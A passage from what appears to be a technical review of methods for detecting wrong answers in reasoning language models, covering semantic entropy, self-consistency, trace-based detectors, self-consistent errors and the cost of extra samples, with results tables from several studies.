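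FORCE also gives RACE unusual input. RACE's extractor reads the answer before writing a chain, and many of the traces never reached the forced answer. Given a trace that arrives at 112 and an answer of 102, the extractor might keep the faulty step or write a chain that leads to 102. In the second case, the chain from a wrong trace looks like the chain from a right one. Under REMOVE, the output no longer states the final answer that the extractor is designed to read. The jump at the end of the stepwise test may have a similar cause.

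Even so, FORCE should be easy for a detector that checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Traces that originally led to wrong answers now mostly contradict the answers attached to them, while traces that led to right answers still match theirs. RACE's average of 53.1 suggests that its alignment score does not reliably detect this mismatch, perhaps because it measures the extractor's uncertainty instead of the probability of the answer.

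REMOVE can leave the answer elsewhere in the trace, where a detector can still use it to pass the test. For example, deleting "Final Answer: 112" can leave "17 × 6 = 112" on the line above. On MATH-500, the version of semantic entropy scores 77.40 for GPT-OSS-120B and 79.72 for Nemotron-30B under REMOVE, possibly because it can still compare results stated in the working.

Zollicoffer and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, whereas Wang and colleagues used 1.0 in RACE's original tests. The lower temperature makes the outputs more alike and leaves less disagreement to measure. Several of Zollicoffer and colleagues' models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-70B, are ordinary models prompted to reason, so the results may not carry over to the longer traces of reasoning models. Although RACE performs poorly, its average under REMOVE is the second highest of the eight detectors.

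### TRACT

The highest average belongs to TRACT, which Zollicoffer and colleagues designed. It uses only surface features of the ten traces, in three groups:

| Group | Raises the risk score | Lowers the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Question marks; wordy steps; steps no longer than the one before | |
| Structure | Hedging that increases during the trace; a sample with unusually many steps; increasingly irregular step lengths | Colons; a long longest step |
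| Content | Different words at the midpoints or ends of the samples; consecutive steps that repeat a name | |

The content features compare sets of words. For example, "subtract 3 from 16" and "subtract 4 from 16" share three of their five distinct words, so their difference is 0.4 whether or not the model should be subtracting at all.

TRACT adds the features with fixed weights, so it needs no correctness labels. Coherence and content count less when the steps look like ordinary prose, since a question in an explanatory paragraph need not signal confusion. If the average step has $\bar{w}$ words, the weight of these two groups is

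$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(\bar{w}-28)^2}{100}\right)$$

The weight is zero for a 28-word step, 0.63 at 18 words and 0.98 at 8. It is also 0.98 at 48 words, which is odd, because steps that long are even more likely to be prose.

TRACT averages 67.2 under FORCE and 68.0 under REMOVE. It still fails in some cases, such as object tracking, where it scores 44.59 for Nova Pro and 53.63 for GPT-OSS-120B. On MATH-500, comparing the embeddings of whole outputs does nearly as well, averaging 69.6 and 72.2 compared with TRACT's 71.7 and 73.8. On the other three benchmarks, comparing embeddings performs close to chance.

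TRACT's stability is partly built in, because it deletes answer announcements before computing any features. On object tracking and causal reasoning, its scores are the same for the original outputs, FORCE and REMOVE. On MATH-500, they change:

| Model | Original outputs | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.97 | 79.68 | 79.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.32 | 69.35 | 69.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.35 | 67.46 | 75.60 |
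| Nemotron-30B | 76.42 | 67.06 | 62.69 |
| Nova Pro | 78.37 | 74.91 | 81.30 |

TRACT's rule for deleting answers probably misses some. TRACT's content features alone reach 80.3 on MATH-500, and one of them compares the last steps left after deletion, where a mathematical result often appears. Part of TRACT's success may therefore come from agreement between answers.

Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests does not show that a detector checks logic. TRACT does not check logic, so if ten traces confidently used the same wrong formula in similar words, it would rate them as low risk.

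Ignoring the answer also makes a detector worse at catching wrong answers. On unedited outputs from Nova Pro, TRACT averages 59.05 across the four benchmarks. A classifier that combines TRACT with the exact-match rate averages 79.05, but it needs correctness labels for training.

### Labels on the reasoning

Another approach is to label the trace. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, built ReTruthQA to contain wrong traces that look convincing:

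1. **Generate outputs.** Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, answered each question 20 times.
2. **Find where a trace fails.** The researchers cut traces at different steps and had the model continue 16 times. They labeled a trace as hallucinated only if more than 90% of the continuations failed from some step onward.
3. **Remove obvious errors.** GPT-4o-mini screened out traces that were clearly illogical.
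4. **Test human readers.** Two annotators had three to eight minutes to find the error in borderline traces. If they accepted a trace that was known to be wrong, it stayed in the dataset as a hallucination.

The dataset covers 57 mathematics questions, 88 science questions and 184 questions that combine several facts. The main detection test uses one hallucinated and one truthful trace per question. Difficult questions therefore can't explain a high AUROC, and any score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5. These are the results for the 7B model:

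| Score | Mathematics | Science | Several-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.612 |
| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.543 | 0.643 |
| P(true) | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.540 |
| UQAC | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.674 |
| EigenScore | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| RHD | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |

Length is only slightly better than chance, which supports the idea that it usually detects errors by identifying difficult questions. Entropy and perplexity retain some signal on mathematics but little on science. EigenScore, which uses internal states, beats both on all three sets. However, there are only 57 mathematics questions, so each mathematics AUROC has a standard error of about 5 points.

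RHD, the detector that Sun and colleagues designed, also reads internal states. It measures how much the model's next-token prediction changes across its later layers, which they interpret as depth of reasoning. The score combines four quantities:

- the average depth over the trace;
- how much the depth fluctuates in the early steps;
- how much attention the late steps pay to earlier steps with unusually low or high depth;
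- the correlation between depth and perplexity.

RHD's weights come from a regression, so it needs labels, unlike the entropy scores. It scores highest on two of the three sets, but GPT-4o, which reads only the text, beats it on the science set.

ReTruthQA's labels still depend on final answers, because a step counts as a failure only if the continuations from it end in wrong answers. If a model makes a false statement and then recovers, the continuations succeed and the trace does not count as hallucinated. The dataset therefore tests whether detectors can tell convincing wrong traces from right ones, but not whether they can find false steps behind right answers.

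*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by labeling every step. Claude 4.5 marked whether each step introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. The labels can therefore record a trace in which the model makes a false step, recovers and reaches a right answer. Classifiers trained on internal states identified false steps with an AUROC of 0.933 for the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.878 and 0.867 for two ordinary models.

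These labels also depend on the answer. The researchers told Claude whether the final answer was right and, if it was wrong, instructed it to find where the reasoning had failed. They discarded any trace whose last label did not match the answer. A trace that reached a right answer through an uncorrected error would therefore be discarded or labeled as a recovery. Because the AUROC pools steps from traces with right and wrong answers, it may also reflect classifiers that learned to recognize traces that would end in a wrong answer. Measuring AUROC only on traces with right answers would test for this.

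Zhang, Gao and colleagues have labels that could be used to test this, but their main results combine right and wrong answers. On two sets of word problems outside their training data, SelfCheckGPT had AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.759 against GPT-4o's labels for the reasoning. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, reached 0.936 and 0.941, and DeepSeek-R1 as a judge reached 0.957 and 0.970. Their method, ConfFuse, reached 0.967 and 0.978. It is a weighted sum of a judge's confidence in the whole trace (0.75) and the reward model's lowest step score (0.25).

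The gap of about 20 points or more suggests that reading the steps works much better than measuring consistency when the labels concern the reasoning, although the problems are easy and the judges may share some of GPT-4o's mistakes. As with ChainUQ, the extra accuracy comes from an outside model.

### Errors that leave no false step

Checking each step has limits too, because a trace can be wrong without containing a false statement. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied grade-school word problems answered by Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model. In 67.1% of the wrong traces, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem gives no reason to multiply 16 by 3. The right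 answer is $18.

Hegde trained a detector on features of the trace, such as whether its equations were true and whether it used the numbers in the question. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.741. But it flagged only 12% of traces that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct traces, so it did worse than chance on this type of error.

Hegde then tested whether the stated method predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. The test converts the trace into a small program, changes one number in the problem, runs the program, and asks the model the new question. With eggs at $5, the program above gave $205 but the model answered $450, so the test rejected the trace.

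The test rejected 81.4% of traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of correct traces. Many of those false alarms probably occurred because the model got the new question wrong, since it solved only 28% of the original problems. Of the traces that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all traces tested. Unlike FORCE and REMOVE, this test checks the method in the trace directly. But a trace with a wrong plan would still pass if the model applied the same plan to the new question.

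## When do repeated samples agree on a wrong answer?

A model that applies the same wrong plan on every attempt will give the same wrong answer every time, so comparing its samples will not reveal the mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They take the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and use an NLI model to compare them in pairs. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing and inconsistent if any of them differ.

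Whether all samples agree on a wrong answer depends partly on how many are drawn. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9, all 15 samples will match 21% of the time, so some of these unanimous errors come from models that would give another answer if sampled more.

### Why disagreement scores miss these errors

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of dataset. Both contained the same number of wrong answers, matched with equally many right ones, but the wrong answers were all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

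| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.4608 | 0.8820 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.6325 | 0.8192 |
| P(true) | 0.6251 | 0.7625 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.7917 | 0.9249 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.8659 | 0.9408 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A score built only from disagreement among samples takes its lowest value when they all agree, so no right answer can score lower than a self-consistent error. If a fraction $u$ of the right answers are also unanimous, they tie with the errors, and each tied pair counts as half in the AUROC. Every other pair is in the wrong order and counts as zero, so the AUROC is $u/2$. With 90% of right answers unanimous, it is 0.45.

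The same limit applies to self-consistency and cluster entropy. Embedding-based scores can still vary with differences in wording even when every sample gives the same answer, but those differences may be unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong answer.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because Tan and colleagues selected wrong answers on which the samples agreed but did not select the right answers this way. The rows for P(true) and the internal-state classifier are more informative, because these methods do not compare samples. They also do worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors seem to look more like correct answers inside the model as well.

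Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But much of the benefit may come from using a more knowledgeable model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's internal states.

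### How often agreement misleads

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured agreement on a much larger scale. Participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question, on GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement, measured as self-consistency, was only weakly related to whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

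The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent but not the most accurate. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The participants did not record exact model versions, but in a small rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mid-sized model but not more accurate.

Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mid-sized model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 35% of the questions. If a model is biased toward a particular letter, its samples will agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong, in which case samples that agree on the right answer would be marked wrong.

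In Ding's small comparison with three Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain letters would predict. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, at least on multiple-choice questions. The overlap doesn't contradict the 9.6% figure, which covers every self-consistent error by the first model, including those on questions the second model got right.

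When a model's most probable answer is wrong, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the most common answer among 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many.

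High agreement did not identify the questions where voting was safe. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, whose accuracy was barely above chance, it was right 28.6% of the time. Bahuguna does not explain this failure.

### Switching reasoning on and off

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reasoning model's trace. Tan and colleagues and Bahuguna used ordinary models, as did Ding in the main experiment. Ding also compared one ordinary model with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points but strengthened the link between agreement and correctness only slightly, if at all. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model would not isolate the trace's effect either, because the two usually also differ in training data and size.

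Althoubi avoids this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of writing a trace, not of reasoning training. The study drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from each of eight model configurations, or 74,944 samples in total. Half come from the two Qwen3 models used for this controlled comparison, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. The five benchmarks are MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions.

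To measure whether wrong answers coincide, Althoubi uses a collision index. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer. Suppose a model answers 17 × 6 eight times. Two samples give the correct answer, 102, four give 112, one gives 92 and one gives 107. Of the six wrong samples, only the four that give 112 can form matching pairs, so the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and 112 wins the vote. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would have been zero and 102 would have won with two votes.

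The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The last two columns include only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in both settings:

| Benchmark | Model size | All eligible problems, on | All eligible problems, off | Matched problems, on | Matched problems, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.457 | 0.374 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.453 | 0.297 |
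| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.130 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | too few | too few |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.642 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 0.746 | 0.649 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.766 | 0.678 |

Matching the problems matters because the index needs at least two wrong answers per problem, and reasoning makes wrong answers rarer. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 eligible problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder than average, and the model might tend to make the same mistake on them whether or not it reasons. Comparing only the 21 problems eligible in both settings removes that explanation for the gap, which shrinks from 0.130 to 0.084. Reasoning still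 gives the higher index on matched problems in all nine remaining comparisons.

Only three of the nine matched differences have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so the conclusion depends on every difference being in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way and the comparisons were independent, all ten unmatched differences would favor reasoning about once in a thousand times. The comparisons are not fully independent, though, because the two models answered the same problems.

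Wrong answer keys could also produce part of the effect. If the key is wrong, a more accurate model will give the true answer more consistently, and the index will count this as agreement on an error. Matching does not remove problems with wrong keys, because the model seems to get them wrong in both settings. With only about 20 matched problems on MATH-500, a few wrong keys would make a noticeable difference.

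Althoubi argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the multiple-choice results, because the weights and options are the same in both settings. This makes position bias a less likely explanation, but a trace could still strengthen or weaken the bias. Shuffling the options, as Ding did, would settle the question.

Althoubi also proposes that concentrated errors are the mechanism missing from Bahuguna's study. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode, and agreement among their samples was still misleading.

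### Fewer problems on which agreement can mislead

Reasoning also makes the model right much more often. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the usable samples were correct, where a shared wrong answer can win the vote. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. For the 8B model, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA Diamond.

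With reasoning on, the correct answer may be less likely to be the most common one on the problems that remain. When some samples were right but fewer than half, the most common answer was correct 6.7% of the time for the 8B model with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Concentrated errors should produce this pattern, but there were few such problems, and the difference could be due to chance.

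Agreement therefore remains a strong error signal overall. These are its AUROCs, with the last four benchmarks pooled:

| Model size | Benchmarks | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| 8B | Other four | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| 32B | Other four | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement works slightly less well with reasoning on, but the figures pooled across benchmarks probably exaggerate the gap. A score can do well on pooled data partly by telling an easy benchmark from a hard one, and turning reasoning off makes AIME far harder than the others. On GPQA Diamond alone, agreement works about equally well in both settings for the 8B model, at 0.742 with reasoning on and 0.735 with it off.

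These results are compatible with the higher collision index because, on MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8B model with reasoning on still differ about half the time, which leaves plenty of disagreement to detect. Checking for agreement can therefore give the same AUROC while always missing a group of errors.

### Confidence after the trace has fixed the answer

In reasoning models, a higher answer probability can be a sign of error, so a low probability might not reveal doubt when the samples agree. Althoubi trained a linear classifier for each model configuration to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer. For the 8B Qwen3 model, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, which means that with reasoning on, a higher log-probability counted toward a prediction that the answer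 was wrong.

The sign did not change for the 32B model, whose confidence weight was negative with reasoning off (−0.080) and on (−0.379). All four configurations with reasoning had negative weights, and three of the four without it had positive weights. Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the weights. Each weight describes the effect of confidence when the other five signals, including agreement, are held constant. The reversal therefore means that confidence counts against an answer once the classifier has accounted for those signals, not that confident answers are usually wrong.

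A likely reason is that the trace has already fixed the answer, so the probability reflects how strongly the trace determines the answer, not whether it is correct. This explains a lost signal better than a reversed one. Perhaps traces that leave an alternative open are right more often than equally consistent traces that don't, but Althoubi does not test this.

Bahuguna found the same kind of certainty in Qwen2.5-7B, measured by the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the next most likely one. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the typical gap on held-out questions was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a gap above 10 nats, so the gap gave a little information about which questions were easy for the model. Among samples for the same question, the gap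 did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers.

Earlier reasoning can raise a model's confidence in an answer even when that reasoning is false. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,042 two-step chains and scored the same second answer with and without the preceding reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B was more confident with the reasoning in 63.7% of chains. Replacing the first answer with a very different false one did not reliably change the size of the shift in confidence.

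Something similar may happen within long factual responses, where one false claim often leads to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later claims were also more common (10,900 versus 2,858), although the ratio fell from 6 to 1 for the smallest model to about 2 to 1 for the largest.

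This may happen because the model takes its first false claim as given and adds details that fit it. But the comparison covers only false claims, so it does not show how much accuracy semantic entropy loses. If entropy falls just as much on true claims later in a response, a detector could still rank true and false claims correctly.

### Do the traces disagree when the answers agree?

Joint scores such as RACE offer a possible way to catch self-consistent errors, because the traces may differ even when the answers do not. The joint entropy can be written as

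$$H(R,A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) + H(R \mid A,Q)$$

When every sample gives the same answer, the first term is zero and only the second, the variety of traces behind that answer, remains. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026) proves that the second term is above zero whenever at least two different traces can lead to the answer, and notes that self-consistency does not measure it. The proof does not show that this variety is related to whether the answer is correct. The second term could reveal errors only if traces that agree on a wrong answer differed more than traces that agree on a right one.

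Wang and colleagues, who developed RACE, support this idea with an example about New York City, but one of its four answers differs from the others. Their AUROCs combine questions on which the samples agree with questions on which they don't. No published test seems to measure RACE, or any other joint score, only on questions where all of a reasoning model's sampled answers agree. Such a test would be especially useful because RACE's chains often restate the answer. If every answer is the same, the restated answers can't cause a contradiction, so any remaining signal would have to come from the reasoning.

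The closest test, *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), uses medical questions and short explanations instead of full reasoning traces. It studies a system that samples eight answers, each with a written rationale, and searches for evidence if they disagree. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight first-round answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The researchers expected the eight rationales to rely on the same medical mechanism when the shared answer was correct, and to give eight different justifications when it was wrong.

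To measure this, they take the concluding claim from each rationale and use an NLI model to estimate how strongly each pair of claims entail each other:

$$RSE = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \min(e_{ij}, e_{ji})$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the probability that claim $i$ entails claim $j$. If one claim entails another with probability 0.9 but the reverse has probability 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. They call the result rationale semantic entropy, but it is an average similarity, so a high value means the rationales support each other. They use concluding claims because full rationales are too long for the NLI model and share so much vocabulary that contradictions are hard to detect.

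A second measure tests whether a unanimous answer holds up against contrary evidence. The system searches for evidence against the answer, shows it to the model and asks for eight new answers. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones.

With both measures combined, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. That implies an error rate of about 19% on the rest, so the combined score carries information that the answers alone lack. But the difference between the two error rates is modest, and the challenge may account for most of it. Wang, Wang and Yang's AUROC of 0.696 on MedQA does not isolate the effect of the rationales either, because their classifier combines 34 features of how the agreement formed.

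Traces can also share a mistake. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges several traces into a single graph, describes a medical question on which six traces called a birth defect omphalocele, although the conclusion named gastroschisis, a different defect. The final answer was correct, but the false step looked reliable because so many traces contained it. If a shared false step leads traces to the same wrong answer, comparing them does not reveal the error.

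Reinforcement learning could make repeated samples agree on a wrong answer more often by reducing the variety of reasoning. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took two models trained on another model's reasoning traces and trained them further by rewarding correct final answers. Before and after this further training, they sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions to AIME problems and used a language model to group continuations with the same meaning. The largest group's share rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B, while the average number of groups fell by about 2 and 8, respectively.

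The traces therefore lost variety in their reasoning as well as their wording, so a joint score would have less disagreement to measure. However, Saha and colleagues built their partial solutions only from traces that reached correct answers. If reinforcement learning mainly makes sound reasoning more uniform, disagreement between traces could become a better sign of error. But if it makes the reasoning behind wrong answers equally uniform, joint scores will miss more of the errors that answer-level scores already miss.

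## How many samples are worth their cost, and can the score guide a decision?

More samples help expose errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that a model makes every time. Each extra sample from a reasoning model requires generating another full trace, so it matters how soon the benefit levels off.

### Two samples or eight

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, using scores that need only text. Verbalized confidence is a number from 1 to 100 that the model states along with its answer. With several samples, the researchers averaged this number over those that reached the most common answer. They compared it with self-consistency and with a plain average of the two scores. The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for different numbers of samples:

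| Field | Score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verbalized confidence | 71.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| | Self-consistency | – | 70.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| | Average of both | – | 84.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Science | Verbalized confidence | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| | Self-consistency | – | 66.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| | Average of both | – | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | Verbalized confidence | 68.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
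| | Self-consistency | – | 63.3 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| | Average of both | – | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

In all three fields, averaging the two scores with two samples works better than using either score alone with eight samples. Moving from one sample to two and averaging the scores adds 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 in science and the humanities. Six more samples add only 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 in the other fields.

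The mathematics figures depend heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. The model gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, so its AUROC on AIME depends on just two or three wrong answers. Without AIME, the average of both scores reaches 81.6 with two samples, only slightly above the 81.2 that verbalized confidence reaches with eight, and the initial gain is 7.9 points, close to the gain in science.

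The wording of the request for a confidence number also matters. In a separate comparison of prompts, the one used for these results scored 69.4 in mathematics, while one that asked only for an answer and a number scored 73.2. A better prompt would probably shrink the gain from a second sample. Having the model reread and judge its trace required another pass and brought little or no improvement.

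### Why the two scores combine well

With two samples, self-consistency can only be 1 or 0.5, so it can't rank outputs within the large group where both samples agree. Verbalized confidence can rank those outputs, but a model may state high confidence in an answer that it would not repeat. Suppose there are four questions:

| Majority answer | Self-consistency | Verbalized confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
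| Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

Self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.75 because the first wrong answer ties with both correct ones. Verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it ranks the other wrong answer highest. The average of the two scores ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones. It would still miss a wrong answer that appeared in both samples and that the model stated with 0.95 confidence.

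Del and colleagues found that the two scores were least correlated when there were few samples, and less correlated in mathematics than elsewhere. Averaging the two scores helped most under the same conditions. The weighting hardly mattered, as long as both scores had some weight.

Althoubi found less benefit from combining signals. A classifier fitted to six signals on MATH-500 did no better than agreement alone on the other four benchmarks, with an average AUROC difference of −0.0003. The six signals did not include verbalized confidence, which may explain the weaker result. A plain average also has no fitted weights that could fail on a new benchmark.

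### What an extra sample costs

Wang and colleagues timed RACE on 100 NQ-Open questions, using the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Generating the main output took 30.91 seconds on average alone and 43.28 seconds in a batch with five samples. Extracting the reasoning chains added 2.10 seconds and computing the scores added 0.82, for a total of 46.20 seconds, about 50% longer than generating the main output alone. SINdex, which compares only the answers, took 43.30 seconds, so analyzing the reasoning as well added only 2.90 seconds.

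The batched time greatly understates the computation. When a GPU generates a single output, it spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. A batch of six outputs can share each reading of the weights, so the delay grows by 40% while generated tokens increase roughly sixfold. On a busy server that already fills its batches, the extra samples take capacity from other requests. A customer who pays by the token also pays about six times as much for output.

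The traces in this test were also fairly short. By contrast, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,066 tokens per problem in Althoubi's tests with reasoning on, and 1,674 with it off. At 7,066 tokens each, two reasoning samples take about 14,000 tokens and eight take about 57,000. If the results of Del and colleagues carried over to this model, the additional 42,000 tokens would raise AUROC by 2 to 4 points.

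RACE also needs memory for its 8B extractor. This adds little when the tested model is the full-size DeepSeek-R1, but it roughly doubles the memory needed for weights when the tested model also has 8B parameters.

For both RACE and SINdex, accuracy on NQ-Open rose with the number of samples and peaked at about 11 samples. The best number for a particular use could be much lower once the cost of sampling is considered.

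### Estimating semantic entropy from a few samples

Another way to save computation is to get more information from each sample. The usual estimate of semantic entropy treats the fraction of samples with each meaning as that meaning's true probability, so it is zero whenever all the samples agree, whether there are two or ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead uses a Bayesian estimate, which averages the entropy over the probability distributions that could have produced the samples, weighted by their plausibility.

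Suppose an answer can have $K$ meanings, and $c_j$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $j$. The method adds a prior count $\alpha$ to every meaning, including those not yet seen. The expected entropy is then

$$E[h] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. For whole numbers, $\psi(n+1)$ equals $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ minus a constant, which cancels out of the formula. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the results in bits are:

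| Samples | Entropy of observed fractions | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two, same meaning | 0 | 0.66 |
| Two, different meanings | 1 | 0.84 |
| Ten, same meaning | 0 | 0.36 |

The number of possible meanings, $K$, is usually unknown, so the method averages over several values of $K$, weighted by how often each occurred on 200 training questions. It also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, so a single sample can be informative. If the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.9, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, and if there are only two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.47 bits.

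The method can also adjust the number of samples for each question. It stops sampling once the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen level (the paper prints this inequality backwards), so uncertain questions get more samples. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the standard estimators to reach the same AUROC.

When the number of samples is fixed in advance, the Bayesian estimate's advantage over the entropy of the observed fractions shrinks quickly as that number increases. Averaged over three ordinary models and four datasets, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.749 with two samples, compared with 0.677 for the entropy. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.781 and 0.765.

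Part of this gain may not carry over to reasoning models. Two samples either agree or disagree, and both estimates rank agreement as safer, so the higher AUROC at two samples must come from the answer probabilities, which Ciosek and colleagues describe as key to their results. But a reasoning model's answer probability is conditional on its trace, so it is not a valid lower bound on the answer's overall probability. The joint probability of the trace and answer is a valid bound, but it is too close to zero to be useful.

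The rule for when to stop sampling could still work with counts alone. However, it would stop early when samples agree, so it would draw the fewest samples when the model consistently makes the same error.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

A detector's score is useful when it changes what a system does with an answer. The system might withhold the answer, pass the question to a person, or choose a different output.

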